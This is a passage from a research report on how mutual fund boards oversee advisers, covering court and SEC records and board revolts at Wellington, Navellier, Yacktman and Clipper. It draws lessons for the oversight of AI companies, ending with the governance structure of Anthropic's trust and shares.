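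Paying for accuracy is even harder to copy. If it worked in Gujarat, it was because two people could measure the same chimney in the same way and expect similar answers. Outside experts can repeat an AI company's tests to check whether it reported the results correctly, but they can't tell from this whether the tests were the right ones, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Paying evaluators more when their results match could even discourage them from looking for dangers that others had missed.

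Random assignment and central payment don't depend on measuring harm. Someone other than the company could choose its evaluators and pay them a fixed fee even if nobody agreed on what counts as an acceptable risk. This would weaken an evaluator's reason to please the company. It would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and the auditors willing to work under the new system could handle more plants than it covered. With only a few qualified evaluators, the same ones would keep returning to the same companies.

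The US results suggest that new outside directors would struggle at a company whose work is hard for outsiders to follow, and a leading AI company seems likely to be one. However, Duchin and colleagues measured success by profits and share prices. An overseer that delayed a dangerous model might lower both and still be doing its job, so we can't infer from their estimates whether such an overseer would help or harm the public.

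AI overseers also risk falling back on comparisons with competitors, as the British boards did with prices. When a board has no accepted way to decide what is fair or safe, its easiest defense is that other companies do the same. If two AI overseers each approved a model because it seemed no riskier than the other company's, neither would be checking the risk itself.

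## What court and enforcement records show about the information boards received

Lawsuits and SEC investigations have made public some of the files boards had when they voted. In a few cases, we can compare what the directors asked for, what the adviser told them and what the directors approved.

### How courts treat a board's approval

When shareholders sue an adviser over its fee, the court has to decide how much the board's approval should count. Three years after the Supreme Court's "watchdogs" opinion in *Burks v. Lasker*, a federal appeals court gave judges six factors to weigh in *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch* (1982):

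- the quality of the adviser's services
- the adviser's profit on the fund
- what comparable funds pay
- savings from the fund's size
- indirect benefits the adviser gets from running the fund
- the directors' independence and care

The Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Jones v. Harris* (2010) and made deference depend on the board's process. If independent directors considered the relevant factors, judges must give their decision "considerable weight", even if the judges would have weighed the factors differently. If the process was deficient or the adviser withheld important information, judges must examine the fee more closely.

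This rule gives advisers a reason to inform their boards, because a complete file helps protect the fee in court. But a complete file helps protect a high fee as well as a low one. A judge who rules for the adviser has decided that bargaining could have produced the fee, and doesn't have to decide whether a tougher board would have got a lower one.

### Investors' lawsuits since 2010

Investors filed more than two dozen excessive-fee suits between 2010 and 2016, according to *Judicial Deference to Mutual Fund Boards* (Murphy, Liubicic and Sumiyasu, 2020). Most relied on one of two arguments. Some investors said an adviser kept too much of the fee after hiring a sub-adviser to pick the investments. Others said an adviser charged its own funds far more than it charged to sub-advise other companies' funds.

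Advisers won all eleven cases that courts decided between 2016 and 2020, six after a trial and five by summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Every court found that the directors deserved deference. One court rejected the comparison with sub-advisers' fees in a ruling that the law firm Goodwin (2018) called the most detailed on the subject so far. Nearly all the suits were over by December 2020. There seems to be no published tally for later years, but by 2025 a paper on these suits was titled *The Demise of §36(b) Litigation*, after the section of the Act that allows them.

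If investors had a 24% chance of winning each case, they would lose eleven in a row only about 5% of the time, so their real chance was probably lower. But these cases weren't a random sample, because some suits ended in private settlements, in which Murphy and colleagues think investors probably recovered money. Advisers have the most reason to settle when their files look bad, so judges may never have seen the worst files.

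#### What judges accepted

An investor who sued Harbor Capital complained that the board had passively approved the fee year after year. Directors testified that they didn't read the review materials page by page. The judge still ruled for the adviser without a trial, because the law doesn't require a board to negotiate as hard as possible.

In a case against AXA, the adviser's chief executive chaired the fund board. The judge thought he might be biased and that the information he gave the board needed careful checking. But the judge accepted the lead independent director's testimony that the chief executive supplied the information while the independent directors ran the board. This establishes that the independent directors had formal authority, but their real authority depended on whether they could have noticed errors in the chief executive's information.

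Other records are more favorable to boards. The record in a case against Hartford shows that directors' follow-up questions led to fee reductions and new breakpoints at least twice, which supports the industry's claim that boards win concessions before they vote. BlackRock's board used at least four outside firms. Two supplied data on competing funds, one analyzed how BlackRock allocated its costs when it estimated its profit, and one examined the structure of the fee.

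Boards also know that a court may read their files. Murphy and colleagues advise directors to keep thorough minutes because these can become critical evidence years later. Thorough minutes may therefore reflect legal advice as much as hard questioning by directors.

The lawsuits probably also overrepresent large funds. Investors can't recover fees from more than a year before they sue, so they have little to win by suing over a small fund. Large fund families can afford consultants and experienced lawyers, but a small fund's board may depend on the adviser for almost everything.

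### Approvals based on incomplete files

The clearest record of such a board is the SEC's *In the Matter of Commonwealth Capital Management, LLC* (2015), which covers two small groups of funds in Virginia. John Pasco owned both the adviser, Commonwealth Capital Management, and the company that administered the funds. An outside sub-adviser picked the investments, so the directors needed to know what the adviser would do for its fee.

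The board of World Funds Trust had three trustees. One worked for Pasco's companies. The other two were independent, but neither had served on a fund board before, and both had waived their pay. At their second meeting, on October 1, 2008, the three voted on contracts for three new funds.

The board appeared well prepared. Its independent lawyer had written a memo on the members' duties and a long questionnaire for the adviser. But the board sent its requests through Pasco's administration company, which also compiled the answers into the file for the meeting.

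The trustees asked what comparable funds paid, and the SEC found no documentary evidence that the adviser told them. They also asked what services the adviser would provide. The adviser described some oversight of the sub-adviser but otherwise referred them to the sub-adviser's answers, which didn't explain the adviser's role any further. The two firms' contracts described their duties in nearly identical words. The trustees didn't request anything more in writing. They decided the fee was within an appropriate range and approved the contracts.

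The second board, at World Funds, Inc., had three independent directors, and Pasco was its chairman. The table shows what happened when the directors reviewed the contract for an Eastern European stock fund in August 2009.

| What the directors asked for | What the adviser provided |
|---|---|
| Two years of financial statements | One year's income statement and no balance sheet |
| How the adviser allocated overhead and other costs to the fund | No written explanation |
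| The amount of fees waived since the last renewal | A statement that there were none, although the adviser had waived some |
| Whether the fund's breakpoints were adequate | An assurance that they were, although the contract contained none |

Somebody had left the breakpoints out of the contract by mistake during an earlier reorganization, and everyone believed they were still there. A director could have found the error by reading the contract. The board renewed the contract, and a year later it again received the same kind of fee charts and only one year's financial statements.

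The SEC fined each trustee of World Funds Trust $3,250 and required Pasco and his two companies to pay a total of $50,000. All of them settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not charge the independent directors of World Funds, Inc., who had also accepted incomplete answers, and did not explain in its order why it treated them differently.

Investors apparently lost nothing. The three new funds paid no advisory fees in the period because the adviser waived them, and the Eastern European fund never paid more than it would have with the missing breakpoints. The law firm Dechert, in *Advisory Contract Process* (2015), called the case "broken windows" enforcement, which punishes small violations to prevent larger ones. The case is still useful evidence because the board's lawyer, questionnaire and written memo didn't help when nobody pursued the missing answers.

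#### A benefit without a price

The board of New York Life Investment Management's MainStay Equity Index Fund lacked information about money that investors were paying. The fund tracked the S&P 500, and an affiliate guaranteed that investors who reinvested their distributions would get back at least their initial investment after ten years.

The SEC (2009) found that the board renewed the fund's contract three times between March 2002 and June 2004. Each time, the directors saw that the fund's management fees were among the highest in its peer group. The adviser urged them to take the guarantee into account but didn't give them the information they needed to evaluate its cost.

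Suppose a hypothetical $1 billion fund pays 0.30 percentage points more than its peers, or $3 million a year. A guarantee that costs $3 million a year to provide would justify the whole difference, but if it costs $500,000, investors are overpaying by $2.5 million. A director who knows only that the guarantee exists can't tell whether investors are overpaying.

The fund's public prospectus said that investors paid "no charge" for the guarantee, while the adviser was using the guarantee to justify the fee. A director who compared the two statements could have asked which was true. The SEC brought the case only against the adviser, which agreed to pay about $6.1 million, mostly in returned fees and interest, for distribution to the fund's investors.

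#### Terms the board didn't know about

In the Commonwealth and New York Life cases, the directors could have noticed that something was missing. This was much harder at Van Eck Associates, which launched an exchange-traded fund (one whose shares trade on a stock exchange) in March 2021. The fund tracked an index of companies that attracted positive comments on social media.

Van Eck first agreed to pay the fund's index provider 20% of the management fee, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Settles With Adviser for Failing to Disclose Fee Arrangement With Influencer* (2024). The provider then planned to give a controversial social media influencer part ownership of its business and have him or her promote the index. It asked for a share of the fee that would rise from 20% to as much as 60% as the fund grew. Van Eck accepted, but did not fully inform the independent trustees about the influencer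 or the new fee terms before the trustees approved the fund and its advisory contract.

The trustees therefore misunderstood where the fee would go. Of every $100 in fees, Van Eck would have kept $80 under the first agreement but only $40 at the top of the new scale. The hidden terms made Van Eck's profit look less excessive, but Van Eck had also promised the index provider some of the money that the trustees might have sought for investors as the fund grew. The trustees also couldn't consider whether the influencer might damage the reputation of the other funds they oversaw.

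Seward & Kissel (2024), another law firm, notes that Van Eck misstated the terms again when the contract came up for renewal. Van Eck accepted a $1.75 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2024). The trustees could have used a questionnaire to ask for every agreement that shared the management fee, but they had little reason to ask about an influencer they had never heard of.

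Advisers can also mislead boards about risk. Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Fund Advisers and Portfolio Managers for Alleged Misrepresentations* describes an SEC complaint alleging false statements to a board during the contract renewal. According to the complaint, the managers had greatly increased the funds' risk of loss in late 2017 and early 2018 while telling investors that it was unchanged. This case resembles the problem facing an AI company's overseer more closely than a fee dispute does.

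We can't tell from these cases how often boards vote on bad information. The SEC doesn't publish an order when an adviser answers every question properly, and it can't bring a case over an omission that nobody discovers, so we don't know whether these advisers were unusually careless or unusually likely to be caught. The orders do show that a board can still receive incomplete information despite having independent directors, a lawyer and a legal duty to disclose in place.

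### Who chooses the funds for comparison

The choice of comparison funds can make a high fee look reasonable even when every number is accurate. Suppose ten similar funds charge 0.50%, 0.55% and so on up to 0.95%, and the adviser wants 0.80%. The proposed fee is above the median of 0.725%. If the adviser persuades the board that the three cheapest funds aren't comparable, the median of the remaining seven is 0.80%, the same as the proposed fee.

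Commonwealth's fee tables show how difficult it is to choose comparable funds. The adviser took a list of emerging-market funds from a standard industry database and left it unedited to avoid accusations of cherry-picking. The list therefore included an index fund and an exchange-traded fund, which are poor comparisons for a fund whose managers pick stocks. It also mixed funds that included administration in the advisory fee with funds that charged for it separately.

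The adviser then picked four funds from the list for two simpler charts. The first compared total expenses. Two of the four funds had a marketing fee of 1.00%, while the Eastern European fund's was 0.25%. That difference alone made those two look 0.75 percentage points more expensive, whatever they paid for investment management.

The second chart compared the Eastern European fund's advisory fee of 1.25% with fees that, for two of the four other funds, also covered administration. The fund paid another 0.20% for administration, so the comparable figure was 1.45%. Even the uncorrected chart showed that the fund's fee was the highest of the five, and the board approved the fee. But one error in the first chart worked against the adviser, because the chart showed only a competitor's marketing fee instead of its total expenses and made that fund look much cheaper than it was.

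The result of a fee comparison also depends on which fee the board compares. Suppose one fund pays 0.80% for investment management and 0.20% for everything else, while a competitor pays 0.60% and 0.40%. Both cost investors 1.00%, but the first fund's adviser charges a third more for its own work. In several lawsuits, investors have objected that boards relied on total expenses, and courts have rejected the objection, partly because the total is what investors pay. That is a good reason to compare totals, but the board votes on the adviser's fee, so it needs both comparisons.

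Most boards in the recent lawsuits got comparisons with other funds from an outside data company such as Broadridge. This makes it harder for an adviser to pick flattering competitors, but the data company has a reason to avoid upsetting the adviser if the adviser pays it for the comparisons or for other services. Murphy and colleagues write that BlackRock's board engaged Broadridge and Morningstar, but they don't say who paid the two companies. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to avoid upsetting the factories that hired them, though a published fee is much easier to check than a pollution reading.

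Directors can reduce the problem by questioning the data company themselves. In a case against Metropolitan West, the independent directors had met with Broadridge's representatives to discuss how Broadridge selected the peer group. A board could also agree on the selection rules before it sees any fees, and ask for an explanation whenever a competitor drops off the list. Neither step requires the directors to know more about investing than the adviser does.

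### The SEC's attention since 2024

Cohen (2024) argued in *Mixed Signals* that, by the start of 2024, the SEC had put less emphasis on the explanations funds publish about their boards' decisions but had made the yearly review itself a priority for its examiners. The SEC issued the Van Eck order that February.

The SEC's examination priorities for 2026 still included funds' governance practices and how funds calculate their fees and expenses, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Division of Examinations Releases 2026 Exam Priorities* (2025). Seward & Kissel add that examiners would look at fee waivers and reimbursements. Checking a fee calculation is a narrower task than checking a board's file, because an adviser can charge exactly what the contract allows after giving the directors too little information to judge whether the contract is fair.

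The SEC's exam priorities for 2027, announced in October 2026, also cover conflicts of interest over fees and complex products (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). Examiners looking into these subjects could end up reviewing what an adviser told its board, but the subjects aren't specific to the contract review.

In July 2026 the SEC settled with an adviser that had wrongly told a fund's board that two transactions didn't involve affiliates. The other party was a trust that owned part of the adviser. Another of the adviser's funds exceeded its risk limits, and that fund's board didn't learn of it until several months later. The adviser agreed to pay $400,000, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Settles Charges Against Investment Adviser for Affiliate Transactions, Derivatives Compliance Failures*. The charges weren't brought under section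 15(c), but the boards had again relied on the adviser for facts that it got wrong or delivered late.

The SEC also has fewer people to look for such cases. It lost 17.8% of its staff in the 2025 fiscal year, more than five times the previous year's rate, and cut its contract workers by about 27%. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) expects the SEC won't be able to examine and investigate firms at its earlier pace. Any drop in SEC cases over the next few years therefore won't be good evidence that boards are getting better information.

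## Fund boards that did dismiss or defy the adviser

The few open disputes between US fund boards and their advisers have ended very differently. Directors of the Wellington and Clipper funds prevailed, and their changes lasted for decades. At the Navellier and Yacktman funds, shareholders sided with the adviser and the directors lost their seats.

### The Wellington funds, 1974 to 1977

Vanguard, now one of the world's largest fund companies, grew out of a quarrel inside Wellington Management, the adviser to a group of eleven funds. John Bogle was president of both the adviser and the funds. He owned 28% of the adviser's shares, according to BloombergQuint's *John Bogle Couldn't Really Succeed Until He Got Fired*, but his opponents owned 40% and won enough other votes to remove him from Wellington Management in January 1974.

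The next day, the funds' own boards kept Bogle as their chairman and president. According to *In the Matter of The Vanguard Group, Inc* (Regensteiner, 1978), an SEC judge's review of the group's structure, the boards then told Bogle to study how the funds could best obtain the services they needed. Wellington Management agreed to cooperate, and even to keep paying his salary during the study. The independent directors hired their own lawyer, a former SEC commissioner.

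Bogle had wanted the funds to buy the adviser outright, but in July the directors chose a more modest plan. The funds would set up a jointly owned company, later named Vanguard, to handle their administration at cost. Wellington Management would continue to invest their money and sell their shares, but its fees would fall by more than the funds would spend on administration. The funds' officers could no longer work for an outside adviser. Shareholders approved the new contracts, and Vanguard began work in May 1975.

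The directors were keeping their existing manager, so they didn't need a replacement. Bogle (1974) said in *Statement Before the Securities and Exchange Commission Public Conference* that the adviser's investment work would hardly change, and that the adviser would still earn about $6 million a year from funds with $1.5 billion in assets.

The larger change was in who informed the directors. Until 1975 the funds' officers all worked for the adviser, whose executives also supervised the funds' own staff of about 40, mostly in accounting. Afterward the directors had a full staff with no stake in the adviser's profits. When Bogle proposed in 1976 to price investment advice separately from selling shares, Wellington Management argued strongly against it, and the directors could read memoranda from both sides.

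In February 1977, with four directors opposed, the boards voted to drop sales charges and take over selling shares as well. According to Regensteiner, the adviser's fees were to fall by about $2.1 million a year, while the funds would spend $1.3 million on selling their own shares. The net saving of roughly $800,000 was about 4 basis points of the funds' assets.

The directors no longer depended on the adviser, but they relied heavily on Bogle, its chief opponent. In *The Inside Story of How Wellington and Vanguard Became Partners*, Ellis (2023) writes that Bogle always came to board meetings with a documented argument for cutting Wellington's fees or moving money to another manager, and that the directors "almost always felt obliged to go along". Relying on Bogle was probably better for investors, since he wanted lower fees, but he wasn't a neutral source either.

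The separation lasted. Bogle (2008) wrote that no Vanguard director was allowed to be affiliated with any of the funds' outside advisers. The separation also didn't ruin the adviser, Wellington. Relations recovered once Bogle stopped trying to take business away from Wellington, and in 2021 it managed $450 billion for Vanguard.

### The Navellier trustees, 1997

Louis Navellier, a well-known stock picker, set up a small-company fund in 1993 with three independent trustees. His lawyer also represented the fund. In October 1995, the trustees hired a separate lawyer, who told them they needed financial information about Navellier's firm before they could properly review its contract. Gould (2001), a federal appeals judge, gives the history in *Navellier v. Sletten*.

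At a meeting in April 1996, Navellier asked the trustees to merge the fund into another group he ran, which would have ended their jobs. They had received no notice of the plan, so they postponed it. They then had to consider renewing his contract without the information they had requested. After an argument, Navellier walked out and the trustees removed his lawyer as the fund's counsel.

The trustees said they would consider the merger once they had seen the finances of Navellier's companies. He refused to provide them. The trustees asked the SEC to help them get the information, but that also failed. The adviser's legal duty to inform them was little help, because they had no quick way to enforce it. They could still let the contract lapse.

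In March 1997, two days before the contract expired, they voted not to renew it and hired Massachusetts Financial Services (MFS), a large fund company. An SEC rule allowed a replacement to serve without shareholder approval for up to 120 days, for no more than the old fee, while the fund arranged a vote.

As its own condition, MFS had wanted assurances that the trustees would leave once shareholders had voted. The trustees were therefore likely to lose their seats even if they won. That makes it hard to argue, as Navellier's side later did, that they acted to keep those seats.

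MFS fell short of the required two-thirds in the May vote. Navellier would return only if the trustees resigned and gave up any legal claims against him. They agreed, and he was managing the fund again about ten weeks after they replaced him. The appeals court later noted that the trustees had other choices, such as hiring a different firm or liquidating the fund, but none of these would have been easy after shareholders rejected their first candidate.

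Navellier and some of the shareholders sued the trustees personally for damages. In 1998, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims against MFS and the trustees' lawyer but let the case against the trustees go ahead (*McLachlan v. Simon*). A jury unanimously cleared the trustees in 1999 after a fourteen-day trial, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 2001. One of the three trustees, Kenneth Sletten, was still in litigation with the fund in 2003 (Hicks 2003, *Sletten v. Navellier Series Fund*).

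The verdict protects directors who refuse an adviser in good faith, but it came more than two years after the directors in this case had lost their positions. A director at another fund could reasonably conclude that the law would protect them but that refusing still wasn't worth it.

### The Yacktman directors, 1998

Donald Yacktman ran two funds named after him. His head of marketing, Jon Carlson, had helped him start the firm and chosen the funds' outside directors, according to InvestmentNews' *It's Me or Them, Fund Star Threatens*. Yacktman fired Carlson in June 1998, but Carlson stayed on the board, where he and three allies held four of the six seats.

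The directors wanted Yacktman to stick to large, cheap companies, while he insisted on buying companies of any size and holding cash when he found nothing he liked. In a letter to the SEC, they also made more serious allegations, including improper use of derivatives and ethics violations by employees. Yacktman called the charges "absolutely ridiculous".

Much of what is public about the dispute comes from campaign documents. Yacktman Asset Management's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (1998) stresses the directors' personal ties. One had failed to get a marketing contract from the firm, another was the uncle of Carlson's wife, and a third was a friend of Carlson's. All three met the legal definition of independence. According to the adviser, Carlson did not, although the directors presented him to shareholders as independent.

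In August the directors changed the funds' bylaws so that the independent directors could set the agenda, request reports directly from the funds' service providers, and hire consultants at the funds' expense. These are sensible powers for a board that wants its own information, but the directors took them only when their relationship with Yacktman was already collapsing. In September Yacktman called a shareholder meeting to remove them, and they responded by removing him as the funds' president and appointing Carlson.

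The directors' main evidence to shareholders was the funds' returns, which anyone could look up. The Yacktman Funds' *Yacktman Begins Proxy Fight in Attempt to Control Your Board of Directors* (1998) reports that the larger fund had lost 15.7% in a year when the S&P 500 gained 9%, and that 95% of similar funds had done better. It doesn't repeat the allegations about derivatives and ethics or name a new manager. If the dispute couldn't be settled, the board would consider "hiring a successor investment adviser".

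Yacktman won about 90% of the votes cast in November, but he needed a majority of all the funds' shares. He cleared that by only about 500,000 votes out of nearly 42 million shares, based on the figures in Financial Planning's *Vote final, Yacktman wins*. Roughly 43% of the shares weren't voted, and under this rule they counted in the directors' favor. In the Navellier vote, it was the board that needed shareholder approval. When many shareholders don't vote, the result can therefore depend heavily on which side needs their approval.

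The adviser also had far more money at stake than the directors. It earned about $6.6 million in fees from the two funds in 1997 and expected to spend $750,000 on its campaign, or about six weeks' worth of those fees. Each director earned $8,000 a year for serving on the board.

The shareholders may have chosen well. The larger fund shrank from $1.1 billion to $307 million during 1998 and to about $70 million by 2000, but its performance later recovered, according to Financial Advisor. Yacktman had refused to buy expensive growth stocks at the end of the 1990s. The directors had judged him on a bad year, and a stronger board might have forced him to change his approach just before those stocks crashed.

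InvestmentNews' *The Yacktman Cometh (After His Directors)* reported that lawyers for independent directors worried instead that boards would become even less willing to challenge managers. In 2004, Yacktman still thought boards shouldn't become more powerful. He told an interviewer, in Financial Planning's *Yacktman's Take on Governance in Scandalous Times*, that investors regard their contract as being with the manager. But he also said that outside firms now supplied his board with information and could attend its meetings.

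### The Clipper directors, 2005

The Clipper Fund's board got an opening to challenge the fund's adviser, Pacific Financial Research, when the firm announced on September 30, 2005, that three of its six principals would leave at the end of the year. The firm's owner, the financial group Old Mutual, planned to merge it into another subsidiary, Barrow Hanley, which would take over the fund. Industry analysts considered the board's approval almost certain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clipper's Pick to Helm Fund May Rock Boat*.

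Two weeks later, the three independent directors hired Wilshire Associates, a consulting firm, to evaluate Barrow Hanley and its competitors. By late October they had a shortlist, and Clipper Fund (2005) announced that the existing team would keep running the fund until the end of the year. The board therefore had three months to choose an adviser without leaving the fund unmanaged.

The directors held nine special meetings without extra pay and visited several firms' offices. They kept the old adviser's management out of their discussions, except for its chief compliance officer. In December they chose Davis Selected Advisers, which invested in a similar way. Clipper Fund's *Form N-14/A Registration Statement Under the Securities Act of 1933* (2006) shows that the old adviser had charged 1% of assets a year, while Davis's rates started at 0.65% and fell as the fund grew. Davis also promised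 to charge no more than 0.50% in 2006. On the previous year's assets, the fund's operating expenses would have fallen from $69.4 million to $41.3 million.

The same directors had approved the 1% fee as recently as June 2005, and the fund had paid the old adviser about $189 million over three years. Their search six months later suggests that investors could have paid much less for a similar service all along. This strongly supports Buffett's complaint that boards don't look for alternatives. But replacing the original managers would have been harder while they still wanted to run the fund, and the board's lawyer said keeping the fund's investment approach mattered more to the directors than cost.

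Clipper's directors had an unusually strong financial reason to care about the fund. The board candidates and the fund's officers together owned about 20% of its shares, worth about $700 million based on the $3.5 billion in assets that the Honolulu Advertiser reported for the end of March 2006. Davis's firm and its people had invested only about $50 million, and the two new candidates owned no shares, so nearly all the rest must have belonged to the three sitting directors.

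Cutting the fee from 1% to 0.50% on $3.5 billion saves $17.5 million a year, and the owners of a fifth of the fund keep $3.5 million of that. Each director was paid $10,000. Clipper's sitting directors stood to gain much more from a fee cut than from keeping their seats, unlike the average director in the ownership study by Chen and colleagues.

Shareholders backed their directors by approving the new adviser in April 2006. But a proposal to turn the fund into a Delaware trust, a routine legal change, failed because it didn't get the required support of more than half of all outstanding shares.

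Many investors left the fund, which had about $6 billion when the board made its choice. Investors had started leaving before the managers announced their departure, according to The Spokesman-Review, so the change of adviser can't explain all of the withdrawals. Davis was still running the fund in June 2026, at a total yearly cost of 0.68%, according to Clipper Fund's *Clipper Factsheet 2Q26* (2026).

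Clipper Focus, a related fund with about $1 billion, had the same adviser as Clipper and faced the same reorganization, but it had different trustees. In October 2005 they approved the plan that Clipper's directors later rejected, though the managers' departure gave both boards an opportunity to defy the adviser.

### UK investment trusts

Boards of British investment trusts replace their managers more readily. These trusts are listed companies that invest in other companies' shares. Unlike the UK funds whose value assessments the FCA reviewed, each trust has its own board, separate from the management firm.

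The Edinburgh Investment Trust, which had more than £1 billion, announced in December 2019 that it was replacing Invesco with a smaller firm, Majedie, after several years of weak returns. The board chose to drop Invesco's manager, who was still available. In 2023 the directors of Mid Wynd, a smaller trust, moved its contract from Artemis to Lazard after the trust's lead manager decided to retire, which is closer to what happened at Clipper.

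The trusts' structure helps explain the difference. Like a US closed-end fund, a trust has a fixed pool of shares, so investors who want to leave must sell to somebody else. The buyer may be a large investor who wants changes.

The share price also shows what investors think of the trust. If a trust holds assets worth 100 pence a share and its shares trade at 88 pence, the discount is 12%. If a new manager wins investors over and the discount narrows to 6%, the price rises to 94 pence, a gain of nearly 7% even if the value of the assets doesn't change. Shareholders can therefore profit quickly from a change of manager.

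Directors usually stand for election every year. Shareholders with 5% of the votes can demand a meeting, where a simple majority of the votes cast can remove a director. Large shareholders can use this power against boards they think are too passive. Saba Capital, a US hedge fund, tried to replace the boards of seven trusts in the winter of 2024–25. It lost all seven votes, but directors know that a shareholder may challenge them.

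A British trust's board can also generally change managers without a shareholder vote, as long as the investment policy stays the same. The Navellier trustees lost such a vote. If they had been directors of a British trust, MFS would probably have kept the contract unless shareholders had organized to remove the board.

### What separated the refusals that lasted

The table compares the four US cases on the conditions that seem most likely to have mattered.

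| | Wellington | Navellier | Yacktman | Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split inside management | Yes | No | Yes | No, but the managers were leaving |
| Independent advice | Own lawyer, then own staff | Own lawyer | Power to hire consultants, taken late | Consulting firm and lawyer |
| Alternative | Running the funds' administration themselves | MFS | None named | Davis |
| Shareholders | Approved | Rejected the new adviser | Removed the directors | Approved |
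| Lasted | Yes | About ten weeks | No | Yes |

A split inside management gives directors a person who knows the business and is willing to argue against the firm, which they can rarely get otherwise. Bogle, for example, had run the adviser until the day before the boards asked him to study it. But Clipper's board succeeded without an insider because it could learn what it needed from a consultant and from firms competing for the contract. The Yacktman directors had a knowledgeable insider and still lost. An informant who has just been fired also has a grudge that the other side can use to discredit him, although Bogle's case shows that this doesn't always defeat the effort.

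Independent advice seems to change what directors ask for. The Navellier trustees had served for more than two years before they hired their own lawyer, and their confrontation with Navellier came six months later. But the lawyer couldn't get the figures from Navellier. Clipper's directors were better off because they didn't need the old adviser's figures and could compare complete offers from several firms, each with a reason to provide the information. The Yacktman case comes closest to showing what happens without independent advice. The directors made serious accusations but had no outside findings to show shareholders, so the public argument was mostly about one year's returns.

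The Yacktman directors also asked for support without naming a new manager, so shareholders had to weigh the manager they knew against one who hadn't been chosen. Having a replacement isn't enough, since the Navellier trustees had hired a large, established firm and still lost. Being able to refuse part of what the adviser wants may help a board more. The Wellington directors took over administration first and the sale of shares two years later, and never had to find out whether shareholders would accept a new investment manager.

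Only the two boards that shareholders backed succeeded, partly because the law gives shareholders the last word. At Wellington, shareholders could keep their investment manager and pay less. At Clipper, the familiar managers were leaving whatever the board did. In the two failures, backing the board meant giving up a well-known manager whose name was on the fund and who wanted to stay. These votes fit well with the fund industry's claim that investors choose a manager and don't want directors to overrule them. OpenAI's directors met similar resistance from employees and investors when they dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023.

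The Edinburgh trust's board dropped a manager who was still available, and the decision held. The board didn't need to win a vote first, and unhappy shareholders couldn't withdraw their money from the trust. This suggests that US boards fail partly because of the rules they work under, and that a popular manager can sometimes be removed.

Four cases can't establish how much each condition matters, particularly when several appear together. All four also became public. If Old Mutual had learned in October 2005 that the Clipper directors disliked its plan, and had proposed Davis itself to avoid embarrassment, the filings would show an adviser arranging its own succession. The public wouldn't know that the directors had refused anything. Such refusals pose little risk to directors and lead to no lawsuit or contested vote, so the public cases probably make defying an adviser look more dangerous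 than it usually is.

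## What the governing documents of Anthropic and OpenAI let their overseers decide and know

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors, but it has no vote on any product. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, but when OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, most of the committee's members were also directors of the company they oversaw. Both bodies work somewhat differently from a fund board, but all three get most of their information from the organization they oversee.

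### What Anthropic's trust can refuse

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who could say no if the company's commercial interests conflicted with its mission. Formally, the trust can respond to such a conflict by changing the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it does this through Class T stock, which has no economic rights and no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

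Before the offering, the trust elected four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan held three of those board seats, and the fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. Common shareholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and outside investors had elected Yasmin Razavi.

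Until the trust filled the empty seat, it had the right to a majority but didn't have one. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, the vote would have been tied, and the company's charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

Trustees can't reject a model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 explicitly gives them no authority over daily management and strategy. They can influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but this power seems to be indirect. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust mentioned "protective provisions", a term that usually means a veto in venture capital,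 but described only a right to notice of certain major actions.

These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares to someone else, according to loops. Trustees who objected would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them before the transfer went through.

To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would need to learn of the problem in time, agree among themselves, and find directors willing to act, and those directors would need to prevail over management. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed only 41% of the time (0.8^4). The trust could still have some influence without taking any of these steps, because directors who know that the trustees can remove them may consider the trustees' views beforehand. As with fund boards, outsiders would find this influence very hard to observe.

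#### The founders' share and the employees' vote

Anthropic's seven co-founders have a special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute this share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary Class A shares, which the public can buy. The founders hold the share through a company, and it disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

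The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in the election of the trust's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a third special class of stock, Class E, which has no economic rights and a vote only on certain limited matters. The board's nominating committee can send some of the trust's decisions about directors to a vote of these employees.

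The nominating committee can challenge the trust's choices, so its membership matters. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that control. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

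Asking employees has some merit, because they know much more about the company's work than the trustees do and may notice if the trust has chosen somebody unsuitable. But they work for the managers the trust may want to restrain, and many of them have a financial interest in the company's success. They also lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). An employee who quits for a rival laboratory over safety would lose this vote.

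### What the trustees can find out

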